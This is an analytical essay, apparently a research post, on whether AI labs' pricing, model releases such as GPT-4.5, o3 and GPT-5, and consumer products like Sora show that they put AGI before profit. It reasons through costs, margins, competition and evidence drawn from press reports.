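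 It may matter more to executives and investors, who are less likely to run tests themselves.

Some customers have good reason to pay more for a model. Rolfes compares Claude Opus 4.8, which costs about 60 cents for each attempt at a typical office task, with Muse Spark, which costs about 13 cents. Rolfes assumes that Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, and that each failure wastes $17 of an employee's time. Under these assumptions, a finished task costs an average of $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark. The two would cost the same if Muse Spark succeeded 87.6% of the time. Still, the calculation shows why a business might buy the more expensive model, and a lab might make one, without any interest in AGI.

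The last commercial reason is rationing. A lab that can't serve everyone who wants a model can cap use so that each customer gets a little, or raise the price until only as many customers remain as its chips can serve. If the lab later gets more chips, it can cut the price even though its priorities haven't changed.

### Reasons to charge less than cost

Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, from March 2026, compares the labs to Uber and Amazon, which attracted customers with low prices and later had to charge enough to make a profit. According to the article, consumer subscriptions are among the most heavily subsidised products, and a lab effectively loses money on every complex query. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the article's figure of about 40% for Anthropic's margin in 2025.

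It is easy to misjudge whether a lab loses money on subscriptions. Park (2026), in *Fable 5 Goes Paid*, quotes Simon Willison as saying he used $110.42 worth of tokens in one day on a $100-a-month plan. Park calls this a bill, but Willison made clear that his subscription covered it. Anthropic may also have spent less than $110.42 to provide those tokens. If its margin at list price were 80%, they would have cost it about $22. At that margin, Anthropic would lose money on a subscriber who had five such days a month, but not on one who had a single such day and otherwise used little.

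A company may accept losses on a model because it earns its money elsewhere. Rolfes thinks Meta sells Muse Spark near or below cost because advertising pays for it, and because cheap AI hurts rivals that depend on selling models. Other companies offer a temporary low price, hoping that developers will build software around the model and find it hard to switch. Google launched two of its Gemini 4 models at half price. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that the price of Claude Sonnet 5 would rise from $2 to $3 per million input tokens on 1 September, but cancelled the increase three weeks before that date, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Anyone who had treated the $2 price as a temporary subsidy would then have had to decide whether Anthropic kept it because its costs had fallen or because competition had grown.

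Low prices can serve a mission too. Altman and Pachocki want to make advanced AI cheap and plentiful, and a lab that sincerely wanted that might charge very little even if it had no rivals.

American courts have faced a similar ambiguity in competition law. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the cigarette maker Liggett accused a larger rival of selling generic cigarettes at a loss to force Liggett to raise its prices. The Supreme Court held that a company making such a claim must prove both that the rival's prices were below an appropriate measure of its costs and that the rival had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later. The Court accepted that a jury could have found that the rival intended harm and sold below cost for eighteen months, but Liggett lost because the Court saw no realistic way for the rival to recover the money.

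The Court was deciding when to punish a company, not what the company wanted. It was wary of treating low prices as evidence because ordinary competitors also cut prices, which benefits customers. Its question about recovering the losses is useful for judging AI labs. If a lab sells below cost and has an obvious way to profit later, it is making an investment, and we need not assume a higher purpose. Selling below cost with no such prospect would be better evidence of a mission. But a lab's leaders may expect to recover the losses by building AGI, in which case the mission and the investment are the same plan.

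### OpenAI's reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated an early version of o3, a reasoning model, on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one pattern turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new pattern. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes tests at two levels of computing that OpenAI specified. On 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private, o3 scored 75.7% with six samples, or separate attempts, per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

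The larger run used 57 million tokens per puzzle and about 172 times as much computing as the smaller one. ARC Prize calculated a "retail cost" by multiplying tokens by a list price. o3 had no list price yet, so ARC Prize used another model's, and over the next year it changed which model's price it used. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded one of the original figures, $6,677 for 400 public puzzles. That is $60 per million tokens, the price of output from o1, the model before o3. The table applies each substitute price to the 100 private puzzles.

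| Borrowed price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, smaller run | Cost per puzzle, larger run |
|---|---|---|
| $60 (o1, December 2024) | $20 | $3,420 |
| $600 (o1-pro, March 2025) | $201 | $34,200 |
| $80 (o3-pro, December 2025) | $27 | $4,560 |

Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported that the March revision raised the estimate for the larger run from about $3,000 per puzzle to nearly $30,000. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thought o1-pro was a better comparison because of how much computing it used, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. That was a reasonable guess, but the December runs had not changed, so the tenfold increase came entirely from the choice of price list and gave no new information about what OpenAI had spent.

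The demonstration was not a very costly signal either. At the o3-pro rate, the larger runs on the private and public puzzles would together cost about $1.2 million. OpenAI presented the results at the end of a twelve-day series of product announcements, and a company that cared only about impressing customers and investors might have considered the runs cheap publicity. A lab that cared mainly about AGI would also have wanted to know how much extra computing could improve the model.

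OpenAI never sold that version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the o3 OpenAI released in April was a different model, adapted for chat and with less computing available for each answer. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. The previous December, heise online's *OpenAI o3* had noted speculation that a subscription with o3 might cost $2,000 a month or more. OpenAI included o3 in its $20 plan, with a limit on use.

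#### The most expensive model and the plan that lost money

In March 2025, OpenAI began selling o1-pro to developers for $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens. These prices were ten times those of o1, and the output price was four times that of GPT-4.5. If a high price showed commitment to AGI, o1-pro should be a much stronger sign of it than GPT-4.5.

But OpenAI was already selling the same kind of extra computing through ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month plan introduced in December 2024 that gave subscribers very generous access to a "pro mode" of o1. At the rate developers paid, $200 would buy only a third of a million tokens of output. In January 2025 Altman posted that OpenAI was losing money on the plan because people used it much more than expected. He added, "i personally chose the price and thought we would make some money".

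Altman had an interest in making the plan sound like a bargain, and he didn't say how OpenAI had calculated the loss. If his account is right, the plan lost money because he misjudged how people would use it, not because OpenAI was being generous or trying to buy customers. That mistake is easy to make, since a flat price is likely to attract the people who plan to use the service most. Altman told Bloomberg that OpenAI had set the price of its $20 plan without a rigorous study. The company tried out $20 and $42, found that people thought $42 was a bit too much, and chose $20.

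#### The o3 price cut

OpenAI released o3 to developers in April 2025 at $10 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Eight weeks later, on 10 June, it cut these prices by 80%, to $2 and $8. The company said that the model was unchanged and that its engineers had improved the efficiency of the software that runs it. ARC Prize retested the model and found no difference in performance.

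Anyone who inferred OpenAI's purpose from the April price would have had to revise that inference in June, although the model was the same and nobody had reported a change in the company's goals. The price cut doesn't show what the model originally cost to run either. If it had cost $32 per million tokens written, OpenAI would have needed to reduce its costs by three-quarters to break even at the new price. If it had cost $6, OpenAI would still have earned a small margin without reducing its costs. Google and DeepSeek were selling reasoning models for much less than $40 at the time, so OpenAI had a strong reason to lower its price in either case.

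On the same day, OpenAI began selling o3-pro for $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, compared with $150 and $600 for o1-pro. The price of its top reasoning model had fallen by 87% within three months.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, has said since it began that its aim is AGI. It has also charged some of the lowest prices in the industry. In January 2025, its reasoning model R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $15 and $60 for OpenAI's o1. Ranking labs' AGI ambitions by their prices would therefore have put DeepSeek near the bottom, despite its stated aim.

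DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that attracting users was not the main reason for an earlier price cut. Liang said that research on new model designs had lowered the company's costs and that everyone should be able to afford AI. Liang described the price as slightly above cost. This is the company's own account, so it may be self-serving, but it is a coherent explanation of how a lab could pursue AGI and charge very little.

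DeepSeek later published an estimate that the chips serving its models over one day in early 2025 would have cost $87,072 to rent. If it had charged R1's full price for every token, it would have taken in $562,027, a gross margin of about 85%. The actual margin was much lower because many people used the service free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night and charged less for another model. Even so, the figures suggest that R1's price, which many people took for a subsidy, could have been very profitable, and that o1's price was high for reasons other than the unavoidable cost of running a reasoning model.

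Expensive research, rather than a high price, may be the real sign of a lab's ambition, but then the evidence has to come from the lab's spending. DeepSeek's prices also reflect its decision to let anyone download its models, since other companies can run them and compete with it for customers. Watkins counts DeepSeek among the makers of downloadable models whose competition limits what everyone else can charge.

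### Prices in late 2026

Prices now vary very widely. The table gives standard rates per million tokens, mainly from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and OpenAI's price page. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from TrustList, and those for Claude Opus 5.5 come from Faisal's *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (2026).

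| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna (September) | $0.10 | $0.50 |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their purposes differently and train their models separately, yet they charge the same prices for their leading models. Their previous prices also matched, at $10 and $50. It is very unlikely that their costs fell to exactly the same level, so at least one company probably considered the other's prices when setting its own. We therefore can't tell from these identical prices which company cares more about AGI.

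A model's price on a single date can be misleading. Until 30 November, Google's two flagship models, Argon and Carbon, cost $2 and $10 under a discount that made them cheaper than Neon, one of its lesser models. When the discount ended, they became more expensive than Neon. Google had provided the discount as credits, and companies don't always treat such offers as part of the list price. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) excludes promotional prices from its list.

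The price gap between a company's best and cheapest models has also grown. PYMNTS reported in August that a single round of price cuts had widened OpenAI's gap from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1. By late September it was 100-to-1. A lab can therefore be among both the most expensive and the cheapest sellers.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises that the new models need fewer tokens for demanding tasks, so a customer's bill can fall by more than the rate does. The rate depends heavily on how long the customer will wait. A million tokens written by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $20 in a batch, $40 at the standard speed and $120 in the fastest mode. The price of the fastest mode will rise to $240 in March 2027.

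## Did GPT-4.5 show that OpenAI was putting AGI before profit?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview", roughly a trial version. It cost $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10 at the time, according to Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. Lockwood's figures of $5 and $15 were an older price. A request with 1,000 tokens read and 500 written cost 15 cents with GPT-4.5, 20 times the 0.75 cents it cost with GPT-4o.

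Altman announced GPT-4.5 as "a giant, expensive model". He had wanted to offer it on the $20 and $200 ChatGPT plans at once, but a shortage of GPUs limited the first day's release to developers and $200 subscribers. In a post that Quartz quoted, he blamed the shortage on rapid growth and promised tens of thousands more GPUs the following week. So OpenAI's customers were already using most of the chips that GPT-4.5 needed.

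Altman also warned that the model wouldn't "crush benchmarks", but said it had given "high-taste testers" a "feel the AGI" moment, a remark repeated in TechTalks' *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?* (2025). The *OpenAI GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), released with the model, called it OpenAI's largest language model but "not a frontier model", because it had no important abilities that the company's reasoning models lacked and scored below them on most tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI deleted the words "not a frontier model" within hours without saying why, as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*. Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* objected to the original wording because some of OpenAI's safety commitments covered only frontier models.

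A few hours before the launch, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that GPT-4.5 was the company's "latest scaling experiment". OpenAI uses its earlier models to predict how much a model will improve with ten times the computing power, and Chen said GPT-4.5 had matched the prediction. He took this as proof that making models bigger still worked.

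Customers disagreed about whether the improvement was worth paying for. In OpenAI's own comparisons, people preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz pointed out that the original GPT-4 had beaten its predecessor only 70 to 30. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called GPT-4.5 a "nothing burger", but Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that it was about 20% better at extracting information from very large data sets. Levie thought banks and law firms would pay five or ten times more for a better model because the alternative was to pay people, but OpenAI was charging 15 to 30 times more.

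### WIRED's argument

*With GPT-4.5, OpenAI Trips Over Its Own AGI Ambitions*, which WIRED published the week after the launch, makes the best-known case for reading the release as a sign of OpenAI's priorities. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. GPT-4.5 is very expensive, and only experienced users are likely to notice its improvements.
2. A company that wanted to make money from ChatGPT soon would have released something more practical. OpenAI was winning more business customers, and its leaders had talked about making ChatGPT more useful.
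3. Short-term profit therefore doesn't explain the release.
4. OpenAI's core aim is to build beneficial AGI, and that requires progress on emotional nuance and soft skills, where GPT-4.5 was strongest.
5. The release therefore makes sense as part of the pursuit of AGI.

WIRED concluded that OpenAI's attempt to build a sustainable software business increasingly conflicted with its attempt to reach superintelligence, though it conceded that OpenAI would call the two intertwined.

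The weakest step is from the third claim to the fifth. Ruling out short-term profit doesn't rule out long-term profit, and a company that expected bigger models to sell very well in 2026 might accept an awkward product in 2025. In the fourth step, WIRED suggests that soft skills could help OpenAI keep its lead over cheaper rivals such as DeepSeek, which is a commercial motive. The reviewer also found GPT-4.5 less annoying to talk to than GPT-4o and could imagine choosing it for that reason alone, so the model had a fairly ordinary commercial appeal.

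The argument also treats training the model and selling it as a single decision. A lab that wanted AGI above all might well train a giant model, but it wouldn't need to sell it, especially when it was short of chips. It could use the model privately to help build the next one. One person quoted by Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had done this with a large model called Opus 3.5, and that OpenAI had released its equivalent under pressure from competitors. If that guess is right, OpenAI's decision to sell the model was more commercial than its decision to train it.

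### Other explanations

Commentators and OpenAI staff have suggested at least five other reasons for the release. They overlap, and more than one may be true, but each would lead an observer to expect something different.

| Explanation | What an observer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had bet on scale and already spent the money | Planning that began long before the release, and a launch even if the results were disappointing |
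| OpenAI had meant the model to be GPT-5 | Staff who remember higher hopes, and a modest name |
| OpenAI wanted a base for later reasoning models | A later model built on GPT-4.5 or trained with its help |
| OpenAI was testing what customers would pay | Experiments with the price, and a final decision that followed demand |
| OpenAI was answering its competitors | A release soon after theirs, perhaps before it had enough chips |

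The evidence for the first is good. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* provides machine-made notes on an April 2025 OpenAI podcast in which members of the GPT-4.5 team discussed the project. They said they had started about two years earlier, knowing that a big new computing cluster was on its way, and had spent about a year preparing before training began. They aimed to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, though it is unclear exactly what that means. The work took hundreds of people and, in one speaker's words, "almost all of OpenAI's effort".

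OpenAI therefore committed itself in about the spring of 2023, well over a year before it released its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists a knowledge cut-off of October 2023, sixteen months before the model went on sale. Mowshowitz found it plausible that OpenAI had finished training in the summer of 2024, decided that the model wasn't worth serving, and changed its mind when it had more chips and DeepSeek was drawing attention. The cut-off date is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it, because GPT-4o had the same one. In any case, OpenAI had already spent the training money by February 2025, so it only had to decide whether the revenue, the publicity and what it might learn from users justified using the chips.

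Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had intended the model, known internally as Orion, to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the across-the-board improvement that name would have implied. Marcus, in *The early reviews of GPT 4.5*, also took it for a relabelled GPT-5. Chen said OpenAI chose the number to match the computing. That is consistent with OpenAI's history of using about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation, since a tenfold increase is half a generation on that scale. But the company could have planned a tenfold increase and still hoped the result would deserve the bigger name. Josh You of Epoch AI believes the real disappointment was in programming, and told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at it than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster". That is an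 outsider's opinion, though it agrees with what the former employees said.

OpenAI itself gave the third explanation. Its launch announcement said that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for reasoning, and Chen agreed, saying that a model needs knowledge before it can learn to reason. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* also presented the model as preparation for a big jump. OpenAI never released a reasoning version under the GPT-4.5 name. It may have used the model to write training material for smaller ones, but has not said so. Building a foundation for future models would explain why OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, but not why it sold the model.

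There is less evidence that OpenAI was testing prices. It did ask developers to report where the model was uniquely valuable and said their answers would help decide its future. But it doesn't seem to have tried any other price, and its page for the discontinued model still lists $75 and $150. Competition explains the timing better. DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model had appeared in January, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same week as GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 before it could serve most of its subscribers, which suggests it was in a hurry. But GPT-4.5 was an odd response to those two models, because it cost far more than either and, on the scores Kahn had seen, seemed to lag behind Claude.

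### The withdrawal

On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI told developers that it would switch the model off in three months. It gave the notice in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (the API is the interface that connects developers' programs to a model). GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written, and OpenAI said it matched or beat GPT-4.5 on many important abilities. OpenAI's published results were more mixed, as a selection shows.

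| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 38.0% |
| Editing code in a set format (Aider) | 52.9% | 44.9% |
| Following hard instructions (OpenAI's own test) | 49.1% | 54.0% |
| Following instructions over a long conversation (MultiChallenge) | 38.3% | 43.8% |
| Cost of a request with 1,000 tokens read and 500 written | $0.006 | $0.15 |

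GPT-4.1 was clearly better at programming, which many developers use these models for, while GPT-4.5 was still somewhat better at following instructions, by five or six points. Few businesses would pay 25 times as much for that improvement.

Altman said that users had been emailing "with such passion" to ask OpenAI never to stop offering GPT-4.5. In a thread about the withdrawal on OpenAI's developer forum, one user called the model "far far better" and offered to pay more. Mowshowitz had already asked why OpenAI didn't raise the price if the model cost too much to run.

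One likely answer is that a very large model needs a minimum number of chips to hold its parameters in memory, however few people use it. Suppose those chips cost $300 an hour. At $150 per million output tokens, and ignoring revenue from input tokens, customers would have to buy two million output tokens every hour to cover that cost. If OpenAI doubled the price and lost more than half of that use, its revenue would fall and it would still need the same chips. A few users can't easily cover the cost of such a model, even at a higher price. OpenAI has not published how much people used GPT-4.5, so outsiders can't check whether this was the problem.

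An OpenAI spokesperson gave TechCrunch a second reason for withdrawing GPT-4.5, "to prioritize building future models" (*OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model*). The withdrawal is consistent with putting either AGI or profit first. OpenAI was giving up a product to free chips for research, but a profit-first company would also have dropped an unprofitable product that it could replace with a cheaper one. If both the launch and the withdrawal count as evidence that OpenAI put AGI first, it is hard to see what would have counted as evidence against it.

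GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for paying customers until August. Users in the same thread reported that month that it had disappeared when GPT-5 arrived.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less compute in its final training run than its predecessor. The exact amounts are secret, but Epoch AI thought it very likely that GPT-5 used less. It explains the drop mostly in terms of technique, though someone who treats a huge, costly model as a sign of AGI ambition might see a smaller one as a retreat.

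Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything after that, including the trial and error by which a reasoning model learns to work through problems. Until about September 2024, labs typically used a hundred times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. Once labs had the methods behind reasoning models, tripling the computing for post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling it for pre-training, according to Epoch AI.

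Epoch AI illustrates this with rough costs for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. Tripling pre-training would then cost an extra $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million for about the same improvement. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match the old performance with a tenth of the pre-training, cutting the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. It warns that the tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies from test to test.

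A lab that cared only about building the most capable model would also have spent the $4 million first. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made this case the day after GPT-4.5's launch, arguing in posts that Axios quoted that pre-training wasn't the best use of computing in 2025 because o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems. He added that pre-training would matter again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

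Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new kind of post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Post-training on that scale takes many experiments, each slower on a larger model, and a lot of specially made training material. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been outperforming OpenAI's at programming, which threatened OpenAI's revenue, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August.

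In this account, commercial pressure acted mainly as a deadline, which helps explain why OpenAI stopped where it did. The final training run is only part of what a lab spends on research, and Epoch AI thought that GPT-5's total compute, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's.

If OpenAI kept the training run small because post-training was temporarily a cheaper way to improve models, it should have returned to bigger runs when that advantage ended. Epoch AI predicted this in September 2025, saying that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It cited an estimate that labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training spending of $2 million would reach $200 million in eight months, and post-training would then be no cheaper to scale than pre-training.

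OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to *GPT-6 Astra上线，AGI时代真到来了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, said the company had pre-trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, and had designed everything from the data center's network to the shape of the model around that scale. The total amount of computing also depends on how long the chips ran, but the remark fits the forecast well. OpenAI also presented the model as possibly AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI probably wouldn't have done these things if it had given up on either scale or AGI in 2025.

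### The router

People also saw GPT-5's router as a turn towards product. ChatGPT users had been choosing from a confusing menu of models. The router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for them, and was trained partly on which answers people preferred.

Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis argued in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* that the router was the most important part of the release. ChatGPT had more than 700 million users who paid nothing. Once the router could estimate how hard a question was, it could easily be extended to estimate how much money the question was worth. ChatGPT could answer "Why is the sky blue?" with the cheapest model. For someone looking for a lawyer after a drink-driving arrest, it might spend $50 on computing, contact several lawyers, and collect a fee from the one the user hired.

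This was a forecast, and the router that OpenAI described didn't assess the commercial value of questions. One immediate effect was to make free users more expensive to serve. Doug and colleagues report that over 99% of them had never used a reasoning model, and that the number who did rose sevenfold in a day. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to the low-priced Go plan to its reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described this as a way to save money. The change doesn't refute the forecast, because OpenAI could still sort questions by value without switching models. But it removed automatic switching for most of the people the feature was supposed to earn money from.

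Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argued that if AGI had been OpenAI's real goal, raw performance would have mattered more than price. OpenAI had raised money on the promise of AGI and also owned one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, and GPT-5 couldn't satisfy both audiences. It was about as good as the best rival models and cheap enough for everyone. OpenAI had matched the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At that price, the request that cost 15 cents with GPT-4.5 would cost about 0.6 cents, plus the cost of any reasoning.

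### Whether the aim changed

WIRED's reading of GPT-4.5 and the product-minded reading of GPT-5 can both be right only if OpenAI put AGI first in February 2025 and customers first by August. Companies do change, but the dates are strong evidence against such a change here, because OpenAI was planning GPT-5 before it released GPT-4.5. On 12 February, two weeks before GPT-4.5 came out, Altman announced that GPT-5 would combine quick answers with reasoning in one system. WIRED itself mentioned that OpenAI's developers hoped to have ChatGPT pick the best model for each request.

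The dates of OpenAI's decisions explain the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 better than the release dates do. OpenAI chose to build GPT-4.5 in 2023, when making a model larger was the best-proven way to improve it. It settled on GPT-5's design after reasoning had turned out to be a much cheaper way. OpenAI need not have changed its goal between the two, and its return to very large training runs with GPT-6 is easier to understand if it didn't.

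The best-supported account of GPT-4.5 is that OpenAI bet heavily on scale, got less from it than some of its staff had hoped, and released the model anyway because it had already paid for the training. Competition probably influenced the timing of the release. The model may also have served as a foundation for others, which OpenAI said was part of the plan, but there is little public evidence that it did. The explanation with the least evidence is that the release was a pricing test.

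The testimony of the two former employees makes the release weaker evidence about OpenAI's goal. After a costly and hard-to-sell release, the illustrative observer gives 31% to a failed bet, 41% to an AGI-first lab that intended such a model, and 28% to a profit-first lab that intended the same. If former staff are three times as likely to describe disappointed hopes when the bet really failed, their testimony raises the probability of a failed bet to 57% and lowers that of a deliberate AGI-first release to 26%. If AGI-first and profit-first labs were equally likely to have made the failed bet, the observer's total belief that OpenAI is AGI-first, which was 50% before the release, falls from 57% to 54%.

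The decision to train GPT-4.5 is better evidence that OpenAI was putting AGI before profit than the decision to sell it. OpenAI put nearly its whole organisation to work on a general improvement in intelligence, without a particular product in mind, and a company that cared only about the next year's revenue probably wouldn't have done that. But the decision mostly shows that OpenAI believed bigger models would be much better. A company that wanted only to get rich also had good reason to believe this in 2023, because GPT-4 had just come out and was selling well.

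## Do consumer apps, advertising and task-by-task training show that a lab doubts AGI is near?

In September 2025, seven months after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that made short videos from written descriptions. It came with an iPhone app, Sora, where people could scroll through one another's videos. This release led to the opposite inference, that the company doubted AGI was near.

### Newport's argument

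Newport compared what OpenAI's leaders had predicted with what they were now selling. In a 2021 essay, Altman had written that software able to think and learn would do more and more of people's work, and that this change was coming sooner than most people believed. More recently, he had compared the release of GPT-5 to the first test of an atomic bomb. Newport argued that a company that still expected its technology to run much of the economy soon wouldn't try to "make a quick buck" from ads beside fake videos of historical figures wrestling, or consider offering erotica to adults, as Altman had just done. Newport concluded that OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars on what it hoped would be the most consequential invention in modern history, and had finally realised that the result wasn't powerful enough to transform the world all at once.

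The argument depends heavily on the word "imminently". A company that expected its models to run the economy within six months would have little reason to start a video network, since it would barely have time to find an audience, but one that expected to wait three years would have to do something in the meantime. OpenAI's public forecasts were usually closer to the longer timeline. As late as April 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that AGI would arrive "within the next couple of years".

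Sora was also a poor way to make money quickly, as Newport's own comparison with TikTok suggests. TikTok is far cheaper to run, so it can stay free and even pay its video creators. Sora makes more sense as a gamble on a large audience. Altman described it in roughly those terms in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, published the same month, when he said that OpenAI was in some sense betting on a series of start-ups inside the company and gave Sora as an example. He also described building AGI and deploying it well as "the one thing we're trying to do", and said he had never been more optimistic about OpenAI's research. A chief executive raising enormous sums would have said this in any case, so his remarks do little to rebut Newport.

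### Other reasons to build Sora and a browser

A few weeks after Sora, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, which raised the same puzzle.

OpenAI may have been trying to build an app for everything. Investors valued the company so highly that it would probably have to take over large parts of several existing industries to justify the price, which would be a natural reason to try video and browsing. Its later decisions fit this explanation fairly well. By April 2026 it was combining ChatGPT, its browser and its coding tool, Codex, in a single "superapp", although it left out Sora, its video app.

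Both products could also have supplied training data. People who use a video generator find its mistakes, such as a ball that falls through a table, and researchers can use those mistakes to make the model simulate motion more accurately. The case is stronger for the browser, because an AI that does office work has to operate websites, and a record of where it succeeds and fails can help train the next version.

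Or the products may have been a hedge. Leaders who thought AGI had a 70% chance of arriving within five years would still want a company that could survive if it didn't. A hedge implies some doubt, but leaders can hedge and still think AGI will probably come soon.

OpenAI may also have been short of top researchers. If so, hiring app developers wouldn't have slowed its research much, because those developers couldn't have done the research. But the app did compete with research for chips.

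The explanation closest to Newport's is that progress had stalled. On this view, making models bigger was improving them less by 2025, reasoning needed too much computing power to make up the difference, and OpenAI turned to winning people's attention with the technology it already had.

### Sora's rise and fall

OpenAI first showed a Sora model in February 2024 and opened it to paying subscribers that December, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. The 2025 app added a "For You" page, endless scrolling and digital likenesses that people could put into their videos. Altman likened the launch to a "ChatGPT for creativity" moment.

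The app at first topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, even though people needed an invitation to use it. But downloads fell by 32% from November to December 2025 and fell again in January, according to Appfigures data reported by ForkLog. By then people had downloaded the app 9.6 million times, but few kept using it. The Wall Street Journal reported that daily users peaked at about a million and then fell below 500,000, according to Kotaku.

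AI Magazine's *Why is OpenAI Scrapping its AI Video Platform Sora?* cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that people spent only $1.4 million inside the Sora app, compared with $1.9 billion in ChatGPT over the same period. The comparison is a little unfair to Sora because most of its revenue came through ChatGPT subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people subscribed for the videos.

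#### What it cost

Two very different figures for Sora's cost have circulated. The higher one, about $15 million a day, is an estimate that Forbes published in autumn 2025. For the cost per clip, Forbes relied on Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald. He assumed that a ten-second clip took 40 minutes of GPU time at just under $2 an hour, or about $1.30 a clip. Windows Central noted that OpenAI was charging developers $1 for such a clip, which made that estimate look reasonable. Forbes multiplied the cost per clip by a guess at the number of clips made, based on an estimated 4.5 million app users. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* warned that the calculation rested on "several moving targets", but it also quoted Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI, as saying in October that the economics were "completely unsustainable".

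The lower figure comes from the Journal, which reported in spring 2026 that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. Its source was one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

Forbes estimated spending and the Journal reported a loss, but Sora's revenue was probably far too small to explain the difference between their figures. A difference in the number of clips is a likelier explanation. At $1.30 each, Forbes's $15 million a day would pay for 11.5 million clips. Even at Sora's peak of about a million daily users, that would be an average of 11 or 12 clips per user each day, counting those who only watched. The Journal's daily loss of $1 million would mean about 770,000 clips if Sora had no revenue, or one and a half for each of 500,000 users. The lower figure therefore seems more plausible for most of the app's life, though OpenAI may have spent much more in the first weeks.

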